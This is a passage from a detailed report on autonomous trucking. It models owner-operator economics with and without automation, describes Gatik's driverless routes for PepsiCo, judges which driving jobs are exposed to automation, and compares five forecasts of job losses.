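The research firm Telemetry argues that manufacturers must design the backup systems into the truck and that nobody can safely add them later. Liu agrees but sells factory-built trucks, and FreightWaves describes Telemetry as heavily invested in the field. Josh Hankins, who runs safety at the carrier J.B. Hunt, is more persuasive because he speaks as a customer. He said that moving away from "a bolt-on retrofit system" gave carriers more trust in the technology (FleetOwner's *Autonomous trucking advances, but OEM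 points to gaps before wide deployment*).

Some of the work can be done outside the truck maker's factory. Roush already adds Aurora's system to new International tractors, and Kodiak is developing equipment with the parts supplier Bosch that either a truck factory or an upfitter could install (FreightWaves' *Kodiak AI partners with Bosch to scale autonomous truck platform*). Kodiak puts its sensors in modular pods, which should make them easier to fit and replace. The companies announced the partnership in January 2026 but gave no release date for the equipment (Transport Topics' *Bosch, Kodiak Partner to Scale Self-Driving Trucks*). The equipment could eventually make small orders practical, but probably only for recent trucks with suitable brakes and steering.

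### The sums for one truck

Suppose an owner-operator drives 100,000 miles a year and earns $71,800, the 2025 average given earlier. If the costs match those of an average fleet truck, the owner pays $51,800 a year for truck payments, insurance and permits, plus 79 cents a mile to run the truck. The owner must then take in $202,600 a year, or about $2.03 for every mile, loaded or empty.

With a Level 2 kit, the owner still drives, and the time still counts towards the 11-hour limit. The truck covers no more miles, so any financial gain has to come from fuel savings and fewer crashes. Fuel costs about $48,000 a year, so a 10% saving would be worth $4,800. At the $5,000 Pronto charged in 2019, the kit would pay for itself in about a year. But the 10% figure came from Plus, and owners who buy their own fuel often drive economically already. With a 3% saving, it would take three and a half years.

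Comfort and safety might be better reasons for an owner-operator to buy a self-driving system. Chinese truckers in Inceptio's study were less tired when they supervised the system, and avoiding one serious crash could save a one-truck business.

With Level 4, the automation fee pays for work the owner now does. The table uses 85 cents a mile, the bottom of Aurora's target range, although Aurora does not offer these terms to one-truck owners. The table also assumes the truck covers 200,000 miles a year between customers' yards and the owner pays $70 a load for other people to inspect, couple and fuel it. It spreads the price of the Level 2 kit over five years.

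| Dollars a year | Owner drives | Level 2 kit, 10% fuel saving | Level 4, 1,000-mile loads | Level 4, 400-mile loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 202,600 | 202,600 | 405,200 | 405,200 |
| Truck payments, insurance, permits | 51,800 | 51,800 | 51,800 | 51,800 |
| Running costs | 79,000 | 74,200 | 158,000 | 158,000 |
| Kit or automation fee | 0 | 1,000 | 170,000 | 170,000 |
| Other people's work | 0 | 0 | 14,000 | 35,000 |
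| Left for the owner | 71,800 | 75,600 | 11,400 | –9,600 |

The driverless truck brings in twice as much revenue but leaves the owner far worse off. A fleet paying the same fee can still gain, because an employed driver costs it about $1.03 a mile. This owner earns only 72 cents a mile, including any profit from the business, so the software costs more than the labour it replaces, and the extra miles make up only part of the difference. For the truck to earn $71,800 by itself, the fee would have to fall to about 55 cents a mile on 1,000-mile loads, or 44 cents on 400-mile loads.

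The owner would at least have time for another job. Working as an employed driver for the median wage of $58,640 would bring the owner's total income to about $70,000 in the better case, slightly less than before. But if the truck wears out twice as fast, payments on it could rise by about $40,000 a year, turning the truck's $11,400 profit into a loss of about $29,000.

FreightWaves reports an estimate that autonomous trucks can cut about $1.00 a mile from an average cost of $2.25. That saving is nearly the whole cost of an employed driver, so the estimate allows almost nothing for the cost of the automation. Owner-operators have even less reason to rely on the estimate, because they have no employed driver to remove.

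Owners would have kept most of the gain from Otto's kit, whereas a per-mile fee passes most of it to the developer. Suppose a $30,000 kit lasted five years and let the owner sleep in the truck while it covered 200,000 miles a year. If the owner did all the other work and regulators counted the time in the berth as rest, about $189,000 would be left, or $149,000 if the truck wore out faster. But $30,000 was almost certainly too low a price for a system that could drive safely with its driver asleep.

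### One truck against a fleet

Owner-operators could lose income even if they never consider a driverless truck. Hirschbach might save about 26 cents a mile by running driverless 400-mile loads between customers' yards. If competition lowered freight rates by the full 26 cents, an owner-operator on the same routes would lose $26,000 a year, more than a third of the $71,800. The loss would probably be smaller at first, because driverless trucks carry so little freight. Goldman Sachs expects them to become cheaper per mile than ordinary trucks in 2028, according to Axios, and the developer Bot Auto says its trucks already cost less per mile from Houston to Dallas.

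An owner-operator who decided to automate would be at a disadvantage in financing the truck. If a fleet could borrow at 6% and an owner-operator at 10%, annual payments on a $200,000 tractor over five years would be about $46,400 for the fleet and $51,000 for the owner. The owner's payments would be nearly $11,000 more than the table allows for truck and trailer payments, which would use up almost all of the $11,400. The owner might not get the loan at all, because the lender would be relying on one truck and a new technology.

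A large carrier can pay for small crashes itself and buy insurance for the big ones, while an owner-operator has to insure against both. CCJ reported that insurers in 2023 expected driverless trucks to raise premiums for carriers of all sizes. FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026) argues that small carriers have neither the margins to absorb such a rise nor the lawyers to handle a crash involving an automated truck. Premiums could instead fall if the trucks prove safer, but an owner-operator would have to rely on the developer's safety record, because a single truck would take decades to build up a useful one.

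The truck also needs people to receive it at both ends. A fleet can train its own yard staff, but an owner-operator would need a hub that serves outsiders and would probably pay more than the $70 a load in the table. Repairs would also be harder to get. International has 951 dealerships, according to FreightWaves, and Volvo has arranged for two dealers along its Texas routes to service its autonomous trucks. A small kit maker could not match either company's dealer support, and a mechanic at an ordinary truck stop may be unable to recalibrate a sensor.

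Finding freight may be the hardest part. At 400 miles a load, the truck needs nearly ten loads a week between places where the developer has cleared it to run. A large carrier can choose the best of its contracts for those routes, but many owner-operators find loads through brokers, who offer freight to many destinations. A broker might also hesitate to give a load to a one-truck company with a driverless vehicle, now that the Supreme Court has decided that brokers can be liable for crashes caused by carriers they hire. Fong reports that the largest broker, C.H. Robinson, recently lost a $604 million case.

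If the truck waits three weeks for a part, its fixed costs come to about $3,000. An idle truck would cost Hirschbach about as much, but the other 499 trucks in its fleet would still be earning money. An owner-operator runs the same risk with an ordinary truck, though its parts are easier to find and almost any diesel mechanic can work on it.

### Hubs, leases, cooperatives and other freight

An owner could keep an ordinary truck and use it for local work at transfer hubs. If each leg is 25 miles and takes two hours, as before, an owner working 8 hours a day for 250 days a year could drive 1,000 legs. To cover the truck's costs and earn $71,800, the owner would have to charge about $143 a leg. An older truck without a sleeper would cost less, but city driving would add to the fuel bill. The two legs needed for each load would add 29 cents a mile to a 1,000-mile load and 72 cents a mile to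 a 400-mile load, so there will probably be little of this work on shorter routes.

The research foundation of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) tells truckers to charge fees for handing over trailers at terminals, according to Land Line's *The threat of autonomous vehicles* (2025). Such fees are sensible because a late driverless truck could leave the local driver waiting several hours without pay. But a single owner-operator has little power to demand them from a large carrier, especially if former long-haul drivers are competing for the same local trips.

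Many owner-operators already lease themselves and their trucks to a carrier, which finds the freight. An owner could lease out a driverless truck in the same way, but the carrier would be hiring only the machine and would have little reason to pay more than the cost of buying its own. In the loan example, if the carrier paid the owner only what its own loan would cost, the owner would fall about $4,600 short every year. The arrangement might still suit a carrier that wanted someone else to bear the risk of an idle truck, but that risk is a good reason for the owner to refuse.

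A cooperative could solve more of these problems. Fifty owners could order 50 trucks together, share insurance and repairs, and bid for contracts large enough to keep the trucks busy. They would also share the losses from a breakdown, so no single owner would bear them all. If members also inspected, coupled and fuelled the trucks, each truck on 1,000-mile loads would bring them about $25,000 a year instead of $11,400. That could be a useful second income, but it is not enough to live on. The members would also still have to find the money for 50 new trucks. Examples of such cooperatives in driverless trucking are hard to find.

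Most owner-operators can probably best protect their work by hauling freight that driverless trucks can't easily carry. OOIDA's foundation advises drivers to "own the messy miles", such as jobs with tight docks, irregular routes or urgent deliveries. Konasewich, whose company makes trucks, agrees that many kinds of work may not suit Level 4 automation for a very long time. An owner who hauls machinery on a flatbed to a different building site each day is much less likely to lose work to driverless trucks than one who pulls sealed trailers between Dallas and Houston.

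However, these markets are smaller, and owners displaced from the highway would push down rates by moving into them. It takes time to acquire a new trailer, a hazardous-cargo endorsement and reliable customers, so an owner-operator is better off starting before long-haul rates fall.

### What OOIDA and developers want

OOIDA's members, about 150,000 in all, own and operate more than 240,000 heavy trucks (Pugh, 2025, *Shifting Gears*). Its public case against driverless trucks is mostly about safety. In March 2026 it opposed the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, because the bill would require developers to write a safety case but not to have the government check it before their trucks went on the road (OOIDA, 2026, *Opposition to H.R. 7390, SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*).

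OOIDA compared this to the electronic devices that record drivers' hours, which the government let manufacturers certify themselves. Researchers later found that hackers could take control of some of them. The comparison is fair as a warning about unchecked claims, though a developer whose truck kills someone has far more to lose than the maker of a faulty logging device. OOIDA also wants developers to publish safety data before any crash, and remote assistants to hold commercial licences. Its members would benefit from the licence rule, which would reserve those jobs for qualified truckers and make driverless trucks more expensive to run.

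The association's foundation warns that driverless trucks could "hollow out the job" if contracts and insurance leave human drivers to pay for other companies' experiments. It wants developers to take full responsibility for every mile their software drives and to pay fairly for the work the software can't do.

Developers tend to talk about drivers as employees. In 2019 Morgan Brewster of Ike Robotics, which was developing a retrofit system, said automation would move people from long-haul work to jobs that get them home every day. Paul Schlegel of Starsky imagined truckers working in an office like an air traffic control centre. Torc's *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) lists hub operator, remote assistant, technician and inspector as new jobs. An owner-operator could apply for any of these jobs, but would have to give up the business and find a buyer for the truck, perhaps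 when many others were selling.

Some truckers want Congress to require a driver in every autonomous truck, as one argued in Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026). If the driver's highway hours counted as work, the rule would help owner-operators more than a better retrofit kit would, because fleets would have to pay for both the driver and the software.

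## Local routes: Gatik's driverless box trucks and the work that needs a person

Truckers other than owner-operators also hear that local work is safest. In 2021 Vivian Sun of TuSimple, a self-driving truck developer, offered to "guarantee" that a new driver could retire as a driver in 40 or 50 years, according to FleetOwner's *Self-driving technology won't endanger truck driver's role, developers say* (2021). TuSimple gave up trucking about three years later. Gittleman and Monaco argue more carefully that short-haul will be harder to automate than long-haul.

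However, they treat short-haul as much the same as last-mile delivery to customers. A truck on a local route can also spend all day going back and forth between a factory and a warehouse. Gatik, a Californian developer, already runs some of these routes with nobody on board.

### Gatik's routes for PepsiCo

Gatik started in 2019 with a two-mile route for Walmart in Bentonville, Arkansas. The trucks carried groceries to a supermarket from a "dark store", which fills online orders but is closed to the public. They covered more than 70,000 miles with a safety driver, according to *Walmart and Gatik go driverless in Arkansas* (Ward, 2020). In November 2021, Gatik began running the route with nobody behind the wheel.

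*PepsiCo Deploys Driverless Truck Fleet* (NACS, 2026) reports that PepsiCo had 41 Gatik trucks in June 2026, nearly all in Arizona. They served about 250 shops as well as PepsiCo's plants and warehouses. One route runs about 4 miles from a Phoenix distribution centre to a Walmart, and another 14 miles between a Gatorade bottling plant and a storage facility, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. PepsiCo used safety drivers for a few years and began driverless runs in June 2025. It says the trucks have had no accidents on public roads. Gatik's remote supervisors each oversee several trucks and make go/no-go decisions but never steer, according to FreightWaves.

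Gatik says some of its routes reach 400 miles, but most seem to be far shorter. A snapshot of its trip board from around June 2026 lists 17 morning runs. Their median driving time was 48 minutes, and the longest took two hours.

Gatik measures its progress mainly in driverless orders, which reached 85,000 in August 2026, according to *Gatik raises $200M to scale driverless freight to thousands* (Wasson, 2026). In January, Gatik (2026) reported 60,000 orders but only a little over 10,000 driverless miles on public roads, or about six orders per mile, so an order can't be a truck trip. At 4 to 14 miles a trip, the trucks had made roughly 700 to 2,500 trips. They had run without a driver for a total of about 2,000 hours, which is a year's work for one full-time employee. One truck working 20 hours a day would have reached that total in 100 days, so the driverless trucks must have been much less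 busy in 2025 than the nearly 24 hours a day that Gatik says its trucks run.

The order count has also grown more slowly as the fleet has expanded. Gatik completed 60,000 orders in roughly its first seven months of driverless freight and 25,000 in the next seven, while its fleet grew from 10 driverless trucks to dozens. Gatik may count orders differently for different customers. Hours or miles would be a better measure of drivers' work, but recent figures for either are hard to find.

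In January Gatik planned to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Gatik launches fully driverless commercial trucking operations*. It had only dozens in late August, so it would have needed to grow much faster to reach that goal. A 2025 agreement with the Canadian retailer Loblaw covers 50 trucks around Toronto (Gatik's *Autonomous freight, at scale*), and more than 20 of those were operating by June 2026. Expanding to a larger fleet depends on a factory in South Carolina, where Gatik and the truck maker Isuzu plan to start production in late 2027.

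### What happened to PepsiCo's drivers

Workers at the Phoenix warehouse load the truck, and PepsiCo employees meet it at the shop to unload it. The truck's cargo box is fixed to its chassis, so nobody has to couple or uncouple a trailer when it backs into a dock. In 2021 Gatik predicted that automation would create work in loading, unloading and remote assistance. That work exists, but at PepsiCo much of it goes to people the company already employed.

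Many of PepsiCo's delivery drivers have always been sales representatives too, and the company says they now have more time to tell shop owners about promotions. That seems plausible for drivers who did both jobs, but it doesn't help someone who only drove Gatorade from the plant to the storage facility.

In their joint announcement, Gatik (2026) and PepsiCo promised "responsible workforce planning" and said the trucks would add capacity on routes that are hard to staff. Jim Farrell, who runs PepsiCo's supply chain, told the Journal more directly that the company could "grow the business without having to add as many employees". PepsiCo expects to retrain some drivers to manage the new equipment, unload trucks or coordinate the people who travel to shops, and to hire fewer drivers overall. It has not said how many drivers used to run these routes or where they work now.

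The trucks would probably replace few PepsiCo drivers. If each of the 41 trucks replaced one or two, PepsiCo would need 41 to 82 fewer drivers, out of the thousands it employs. In a private fleet of 3,000 drivers, about that many would leave through normal turnover in two months. Leaving their jobs unfilled would also save money, since private fleets spent more than $12,000 to replace a driver in 2025, according to an industry survey cited in *Gatik driverless trucks make money on fixed routes* (Neely, 2026).

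Some of these losses would not show up in the figures for heavy-truck drivers. The Phoenix truck is rated at 26,000 pounds, and both the commercial licence requirement and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' heavy-truck category start at 26,001. Its former driver would probably count as a light-truck driver, a lower-paid occupation than heavy-truck driver.

### Why a short fixed route can be easier

A developer has to show that its software can handle whatever the truck meets on its route. On a fixed route, engineers can map every junction, learn which docks are awkward and test the same turns repeatedly. Gatik's 70,000 supervised miles in Bentonville were equivalent to 35,000 trips over the same two miles. The same mileage spread evenly over a city with 3,500 miles of streets would cover each street 20 times. Neely notes that a company can also seek approval one corridor at a time.

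Low speeds help too. A truck at 35 miles an hour has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 65, and it can usually stop in its lane without much danger. But local streets have pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars, which interstates mostly don't. Software can learn to handle these without practicing on each street. By September 2025 Waymo's robotaxis were making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo took well over a decade to get there, but a fixed route lets a smaller company start earning money before its software can drive everywhere.

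Even among Gatik's routes, driverless trucks work best on the repetitive ones. PepsiCo's trucks do well on the Gatorade run, while trucks that go to shops are more likely to encounter congestion or find another vehicle at the dock. A human driver could get out and ask the other driver to move.

California's regulators similarly bar driverless heavy trucks from local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, except on a direct route between warehouses, terminals and other non-residential sites. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies this by citing the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres. The rule allows much of what Gatik does but blocks most home deliveries by heavy truck, even when the two kinds of trip are the same length.

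Whether a driver's job will last therefore depends less on distance than on whether the truck repeats its route and whether someone is already at the destination to do the work the driver used to do there.

### Deliveries to homes, shops and restaurants

Parcel drivers spend much of the day on foot. Allen, Piecyk and colleagues studied parcel rounds in central London in 2018 and found that walking could take up 62% of the time. A suburban driver walks less but still has to find the right parcel and carry it to a door at well over 100 stops a day, and at most of them nobody is waiting to unload the van.

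A self-driving parcel van would probably carry a courier, because its stops are a minute or two apart and sending another worker to meet it would be pointless. The van could drive slowly along the street while the courier walked, then pick them up at the next corner. This would save some time at every stop, so the company would need somewhat fewer couriers for the same parcels. Drones and pavement robots threaten the courier's job more, because they can replace the person altogether. They already deliver some meals and small grocery orders, but they can't handle a sofa or 150 assorted parcels.

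Deliveries to shops and restaurants are in between. PepsiCo has shown that an employee who isn't on the truck can unload it, but this saves labour only if the employee doesn't have to make the same journey. Suppose a driver spends six hours of a shift unloading at eight shops and two hours driving between them. If the truck drives itself and the worker follows by car, the company still pays for eight hours. It saves the two hours only if somebody at each shop can unload the truck, or if one worker can stay at a large shop and meet several trucks. Driverless delivery therefore suits supermarkets with docks and their own staff, but not small restaurants that expect the driver to wheel boxes into the kitchen.

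Less-than-truckload pickup and delivery has the additional problem that customers share trailers. With nobody on board, a forklift operator at the second stop could take the third customer's pallet. Many customers also have no loading dock and need the driver to lower the freight on a lift at the back of the truck. A typical stop takes perhaps 15 to 30 minutes. Customers' staff could do this work at big factories, but probably not at most stops on a city route.

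### Loads that need attention on the way

Securing and covering a flatbed load can take from half an hour to two hours. Workers at a steel mill or timber yard could do this before the truck leaves, but the load can loosen on the road. Federal rules require the driver to check it within the first 50 miles, and after that at least every 150 miles or three hours. A driverless flatbed on a long trip would need people to meet it along the route, sensors that regulators accepted as a substitute, or a change in the rule. A 30-mile run between a mill and a rail yard would need no check on the road, so short flatbed routes are easier to automate than long ones.

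Tankers need a person mainly for unloading. Emptying a petrol tanker usually takes between half an hour and an hour, and federal rules require a qualified person to attend a tank of hazardous material while it loads or unloads. That person doesn't have to be the driver. A chemical plant could train its own staff, but a petrol station with one cashier would struggle to do the same. Liquids also slosh in a partly filled tank and can help tip the truck over, so driving a tanker takes extra care even when the cargo is harmless, such as milk.

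Oversized loads change from trip to trip. They usually need a permit, often travel only by daylight and may have escort vehicles to warn the driver of low bridges or tight turns. With some wind turbine blades, a second person steers the rear wheels. There are so few of these trips that a developer would have little chance to rehearse one and little to gain from automating it.

Driving is a small part of the work in a household move. A crew can take most of a day to pack a family's house and load the truck, and someone must list the contents and take responsibility for any damage. But the crew that loads the truck in Dallas does not need to travel with it to Phoenix. Some moving companies already leave a container for the customer to fill, then haul it as ordinary freight. A driverless truck could do the highway part, so a long-distance mover's driving work is less secure than the packing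 and carrying.

California bars driverless trucks from all this work except ordinary flatbed freight. Its ban on hazardous goods covers only loads that must carry a federal warning placard, which excludes products such as household cleaners. The bans are weak evidence about the long term, because Cannon (2026), in *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, describes those on bulk liquids, oversized loads and household moves as applying "initially". Regulators could lift them, but that would not in itself change who chains the load or handles the hose.

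### Ports and freight terminals

A port driver's visit to a container terminal in Los Angeles or Long Beach often takes more than an hour, much of it in queues. The driver also shows identification at the gate and checks that the container has locked onto its wheeled frame, but terminal staff could do both jobs. Many port truckers are owner-operators whom carriers pay by the load, so the carriers don't pay for much of the waiting now. A driverless truck can wait without wages, but it would therefore save carriers less than it appears.

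Driverless trucks already move containers inside some Chinese ports, and Pony.ai and SANY designed their convoys partly for short container hauls. Many American port routes are short and repetitive, like Gatik's, but crowded gates and roads make them harder than the Gatorade run. Driverless trucks do not yet haul port containers on American public roads at large scale.

Linehaul drivers, who run between less-than-truckload terminals, have one of the jobs in trucking most exposed to automation. Dock workers load and unload the trailers. The driver may have to hook up two short trailers, which takes perhaps half an hour, but a yard worker could do that. The same trucks run between the same terminals every night, and the carrier owns both yards, so it would not have to build hubs.

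Developers noticed this early. According to FleetOwner, TuSimple had covered more than 160,000 miles with the parcel company UPS by December 2021, with a safety driver in every truck. In China, the 557-mile run that Shuangying Li supervised alone started at a Deppon Express depot. A person was at the wheel in both cases, so they support the view that software suits these routes but don't prove that a carrier can run a whole network of them driverless.

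### Pay, hours and nights at home

A long-haul driver who moves to local work could end up much better or much worse off. Less-than-truckload pickup and delivery paid about $79,000 for a full-time year in 2025, while the median delivery driver in a van or light truck earned $42,770 in 2024.

Annual pay makes long-haul work look better paid than it is, because the weeks are so long. A driver who is on duty for 60 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, works 3,000 hours. That driver would make about $20 an hour at the for-hire median of $60,320 in May 2025, or about $25 at the trucking association's 2023 figure of $76,420 for truckload drivers. A delivery driver on a 40-hour week makes about $20.50 an hour. Moving to a van could therefore cut a trucker's income by more than a quarter while hardly changing the hourly rate. The trucker would get back about 20 hours a week, but that wouldn't make up for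 the lost income if their mortgage was based on the old pay.

Some delivery drivers earn far more than the median. The Teamsters' current contract with UPS raises average pay for experienced full-time drivers to $49 an hour before it expires in 2028. Drivers of vans up to 10,000 pounds also generally have a right to overtime pay, unlike most long-haul truckers.

Long-haul drivers commonly spend a week or more at a time away from home, while most local drivers sleep at home. Jobs that get drivers home can still have unusual hours. Fuel tankers run around the clock, city delivery can start before dawn, and linehaul drivers mostly work at night, though many get home every day. Flatbed and household moving jobs can also be long-haul, so a driver who chooses them for protection from automation may spend as many nights in the cab as other long-haul drivers.

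The work can also be much harder physically. A 58-year-old trucker who has spent twenty years on the interstate may not want to carry parcels up stairs or pull a tarpaulin over a load of steel in the rain. The best local jobs are limited, and carriers often give the good shifts to people with seniority, which a newcomer from long-haul lacks.

In the table, exposure means the chance that a carrier could do without the driver within about ten years. The ratings are inferences, and the last column shows how well the evidence supports them.

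| Role | Observed by late 2026 | Inferred exposure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle between fixed sites | Driverless: Gatik for PepsiCo, Aurora for Detmar | High | Strong on the driving, weak on job losses |
| Warehouse to large shops | Driverless: Gatik, with PepsiCo staff unloading | Medium to high | Moderate |
| Less-than-truckload linehaul | Trucks with a person at the wheel in the US and China | High | Moderate |
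| Port haulage | Driverless inside some Chinese ports | Medium to high | Moderate inside ports, weak on public roads |
| Less-than-truckload pickup and delivery | No known driverless service | Low to medium | Weak |
| Deliveries into restaurants and small shops | Few sites that suit a truck without a driver | Low to medium | Weak |
| Parcels to homes | Robotaxis on city streets; drones and robots with small orders | Low for a mixed van load, higher for small orders | Moderate on the driving, weak on the handover |
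| Flatbed, short fixed route | No known driverless service | Medium | Weak |
| Flatbed, long or varied route | No known driverless service | Low to medium | Weak |
| Tanker | No known driverless service; barred in California | Low to medium | Weak |
| Oversized load | No known driverless service; barred in California | Low | Weak |
| Household move | No known driverless service; barred in California | Low for the crew, medium for long-distance driving | Weak |

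## How many jobs are at risk: five forecasts compared

Between 2018 and 2022, five groups of researchers estimated how many drivers automation could affect, and their answers ranged from fewer than 300,000 to more than a million. All five wrote before Aurora began hauling freight in Texas, so they had to guess how driverless trucks would work, what they would cost and how quickly carriers would buy them.

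### Three counts of exposed drivers

In *Driverless?*, Viscelli (2018) described six ways carriers might use self-driving trucks, based on interviews with engineers, developers, carriers and drivers. He thought transfer hubs were the most likely unless governments intervened. To find the jobs that hubs would threaten, he looked for parts of the industry with long highway runs, few tasks besides driving, and companies large enough to buy the technology.

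He counted 294,000 such drivers: 211,000 at truckload carriers, 51,000 at less-than-truckload carriers and 32,000 at parcel companies. The 83,000 less-than-truckload and parcel drivers had some of the best jobs in trucking. Many belonged to unions, which helped raise their average pay to about $69,000 in less-than-truckload and $60,000 in parcel, compared with $47,000 to $54,000 in truckload.

The 294,000 figure is the number of people in exposed jobs, and it has no firm date. Press reports gave conflicting timeframes, with 25 years in Fleet Maintenance's *Study projects autonomous trucks could replace nearly 300,000 long-haul drivers* and ten in AASHTO Journal. Viscelli's most aggressive timeline put driverless trucks on a few stretches of highway within three years, which was about four years too early.

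Viscelli also expected new local driving jobs, perhaps more than the number lost, including over 100,000 connected with the hubs. His main worry was that the new jobs would be worse than the old ones. Local pickup and delivery drivers earned about $35,600 on average, roughly half as much as long-distance drivers at less-than-truckload carriers.

Gittleman and Monaco tested media claims that automation would soon wipe out millions of truck-driving jobs, and concluded that it could remove about 400,000 at most. To estimate what share of drivers were long-haul, they used the Vehicle Inventory and Use Survey, in which the federal government asked truck owners in 2002 how far from base their trucks usually ran. The data were already old when they used them, but a new edition of the survey, covering 2021, came out only after all five forecasts.

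Groshen and colleagues (2019) used simulations and the views of industry experts to reach a much higher estimate, that full automation would eliminate 60% to 65% of heavy-truck driving jobs. That would be 1.2 to 1.3 million of the 2.06 million people employed in those jobs in May 2025. To lose that many, trucking would have to automate a lot of local work as well as long-haul. According to Waschik, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, Groshen and colleagues also looked at other driving jobs and expected losses of 1.3 to 2.3 million over 30 years. But they expected the national unemployment rate to rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, because the losses would be spread over decades.

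### A model of the whole economy

Waschik and colleagues worked for the US Department of Transportation, and thought earlier research had paid too little attention to the benefits of cheaper freight. They used a computable general equilibrium model, which represents the economy as industries and households that change what they buy and whom they hire as prices change. They ran it over 30 years, first without driverless trucks and then with slow, medium and fast adoption. They assumed that ten years after the technology goes on sale, 19% of new long-haul trucks are driverless in the slow case, 48% in the medium case and 75% in the fast case.

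The researchers assumed that automation would add $100,000 to the price of a truck at first and eventually $50,000, that it would cut fuel use by about 5%, and that each truck would do more work because it would rarely have to stop. People would still drive just under a fifth of long-haul trucks, for jobs such as hauling hazardous loads and crossing borders. In their forecast, employment at for-hire carriers after 30 years is 20% to 25% lower than it would have been without automation. In private fleets, which do much less long-haul work, it is 4% to 5% lower.

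Most of this result follows from the assumptions. The steps are clearest in a revised version, *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy* (Taylor and Waschik, 2022). Heavy-truck drivers account for about 59% of for-hire carriers' wage bill, 51.5% of those drivers are long-haul, and the paper assumes that software can replace 80% of the long-haul drivers. Multiplying the three gives a 24% cut in the labour needed to move the same freight. Cheaper trucking then raises the carriers' output by about 8%, partly by taking freight from railways, so employment ends up 17% to 20% lower.

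These percentages are relative to a future in which trucking keeps growing, so they are easy to misread. Waschik and colleagues assumed that trucking jobs would otherwise grow by about 1.8% a year, or roughly 70% over 30 years. If for-hire carriers employed 25% fewer people than they would with that growth, they would still employ about 28% more than at the start.

Long-haul drivers do much worse. The model starts with 559,000 of them and projects around 950,000 after 30 years without automation. If people still drive just under a fifth of the trucks, about 175,000 drivers remain, less than a third of the original number. A headline figure of 20% to 25% averages long-haul drivers with local drivers, mechanics and office staff, so readers can miss the loss of most long-haul driving jobs.

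In the model, total US employment also averages 26,400 to 35,100 jobs higher with automation. This is weak evidence that displaced truckers would find other work, because the researchers fixed the supply of labour in advance and let wages adjust until employers wanted to hire roughly that many people. A model built this way could hardly produce lasting unemployment. It also doesn't track where individual truckers go or what they earn.

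### Counting hours instead of jobs

Mohan and Vaishnav (2022) asked how much of long-haul drivers' time a transfer-hub system would affect. In this system, software would drive the highway part of each route and people would drive the rest. The researchers used the 2017 Commodity Flow Survey, a federal sample of 5.9 million shipments, and selected nearly 1.5 million that travelled more than 150 miles by truck. They then used Google Maps to divide each route into highway, where traffic averages at least 50 miles an hour, and urban or suburban roads.

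They measured the work in "operator-hours". Their algorithm splits the urban driving equally between the two ends of the trip and limits the driver to 11 hours of driving between rests. If H is the number of highway hours and U the number of urban hours, then for a trip too long to finish in one day:

highway hours possible on day one = 11 – U ÷ 2

rests = (H – highway hours possible on day one) ÷ 11, rounded up

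highway operator-hours = H + 10 × rests

On a trip with 16 highway hours and 1 urban hour, the driver spends half an hour reaching the highway. That leaves 10.5 hours of driving on the first day and 5.5 highway hours for the next. Dividing 5.5 by the daily limit of 11 driving hours gives 0.5, which rounds up to one 10-hour rest. The highway part therefore takes 16 + 10 = 26 operator-hours. The urban part takes 1, because the driver can finish the last half-hour on the second day without another rest. Software could take over 26 of the 27 operator-hours, or 96%.

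If the algorithm counted only driving, the share would be 16 of 17, or 94%. Operator-hours therefore measure how long a trip occupies a driver, including time asleep in the truck. They are a fair measure of the driver's time away from home but a poor measure of paid work, because carriers usually don't pay drivers for rest time.

Counting rest also gives long trips more weight in the total. Suppose a second trip has 4 highway hours and 1 urban hour, which a driver can complete in a day. The highway share of the two trips together is 94% with rest counted (30 of 32 operator-hours) and 91% without it (20 of 22 driving hours). The algorithm also leaves out the time local drivers spend at docks and hubs, which makes a larger difference. In the earlier hub example, each load needed four hours of local drivers' work, including coupling and paperwork. With 16 hours on the highway, software would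 take over 16 of 20 working hours, or 80%.

Mohan and Vaishnav found that hubs could affect 94% of long-haul operator-hours if the trucks could drive nationwide in all weather. Automating only trips within and between southern states, where developers were testing, would affect 10%. Adding the rest of the country from April to September would raise the share to more than half, and adding trips of over 500 miles all year round would raise it by another 33 percentage points.

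The 10% case is closest to what developers are doing in 2026, since their highway routes are in Texas and neighbouring states. But it assumes that software drives every suitable long-haul trip in the South, and today's automated fleets carry only a tiny part of that freight.

Mohan and Vaishnav also tested the claim that new short-haul work would make up for the loss. They assumed that cheaper, faster trucking would raise demand by 50%, and found that the share of hours at risk fell only from 94% to 89%. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If people keep 6 of every 100 operator-hours, a 50% increase in freight raises that to 9, which is still a loss of 91. Freight would have to grow to almost 17 times its original level to restore all 100.

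Mohan and Vaishnav thought even 50% growth in truck freight was unlikely, because trucks already carry about 70% of US freight by weight and much of the rest goes by rail for reasons other than price. No plausible growth in freight would therefore create enough short-haul work at hubs to replace most of the lost hours.

Mohan and Vaishnav also interviewed five truck drivers, who saw no major obstacle to automating highway driving but mostly disliked the idea of moving to short-haul. Truckload carriers usually pay by the mile, so shorter trips mean more unpaid waiting for each paid mile. Mohan and Vaishnav acknowledged that five drivers are too few to represent the occupation, but the drivers' objection makes sense under per-mile pay.

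### Why the totals differ

| Forecast | Drivers or freight covered | Adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscelli | Long-distance truckload, less-than-truckload and parcel drivers | Widespread use of hubs | Up to 294,000 jobs lost, with new local jobs |
| Groshen and colleagues | All heavy-truck drivers | Full | 60–65% of jobs lost |
| Gittleman and Monaco | Long-haul drivers, estimated from a 2002 survey | Full | At most about 400,000 jobs lost |
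| Waschik and colleagues | 559,000 employed long-haul drivers | Three speeds over 30 years | For-hire employment 20–25% below its expected level |
| Mohan and Vaishnav | Truck shipments of more than 150 miles | From southern states to the whole country | 10–94% of operator-hours affected |

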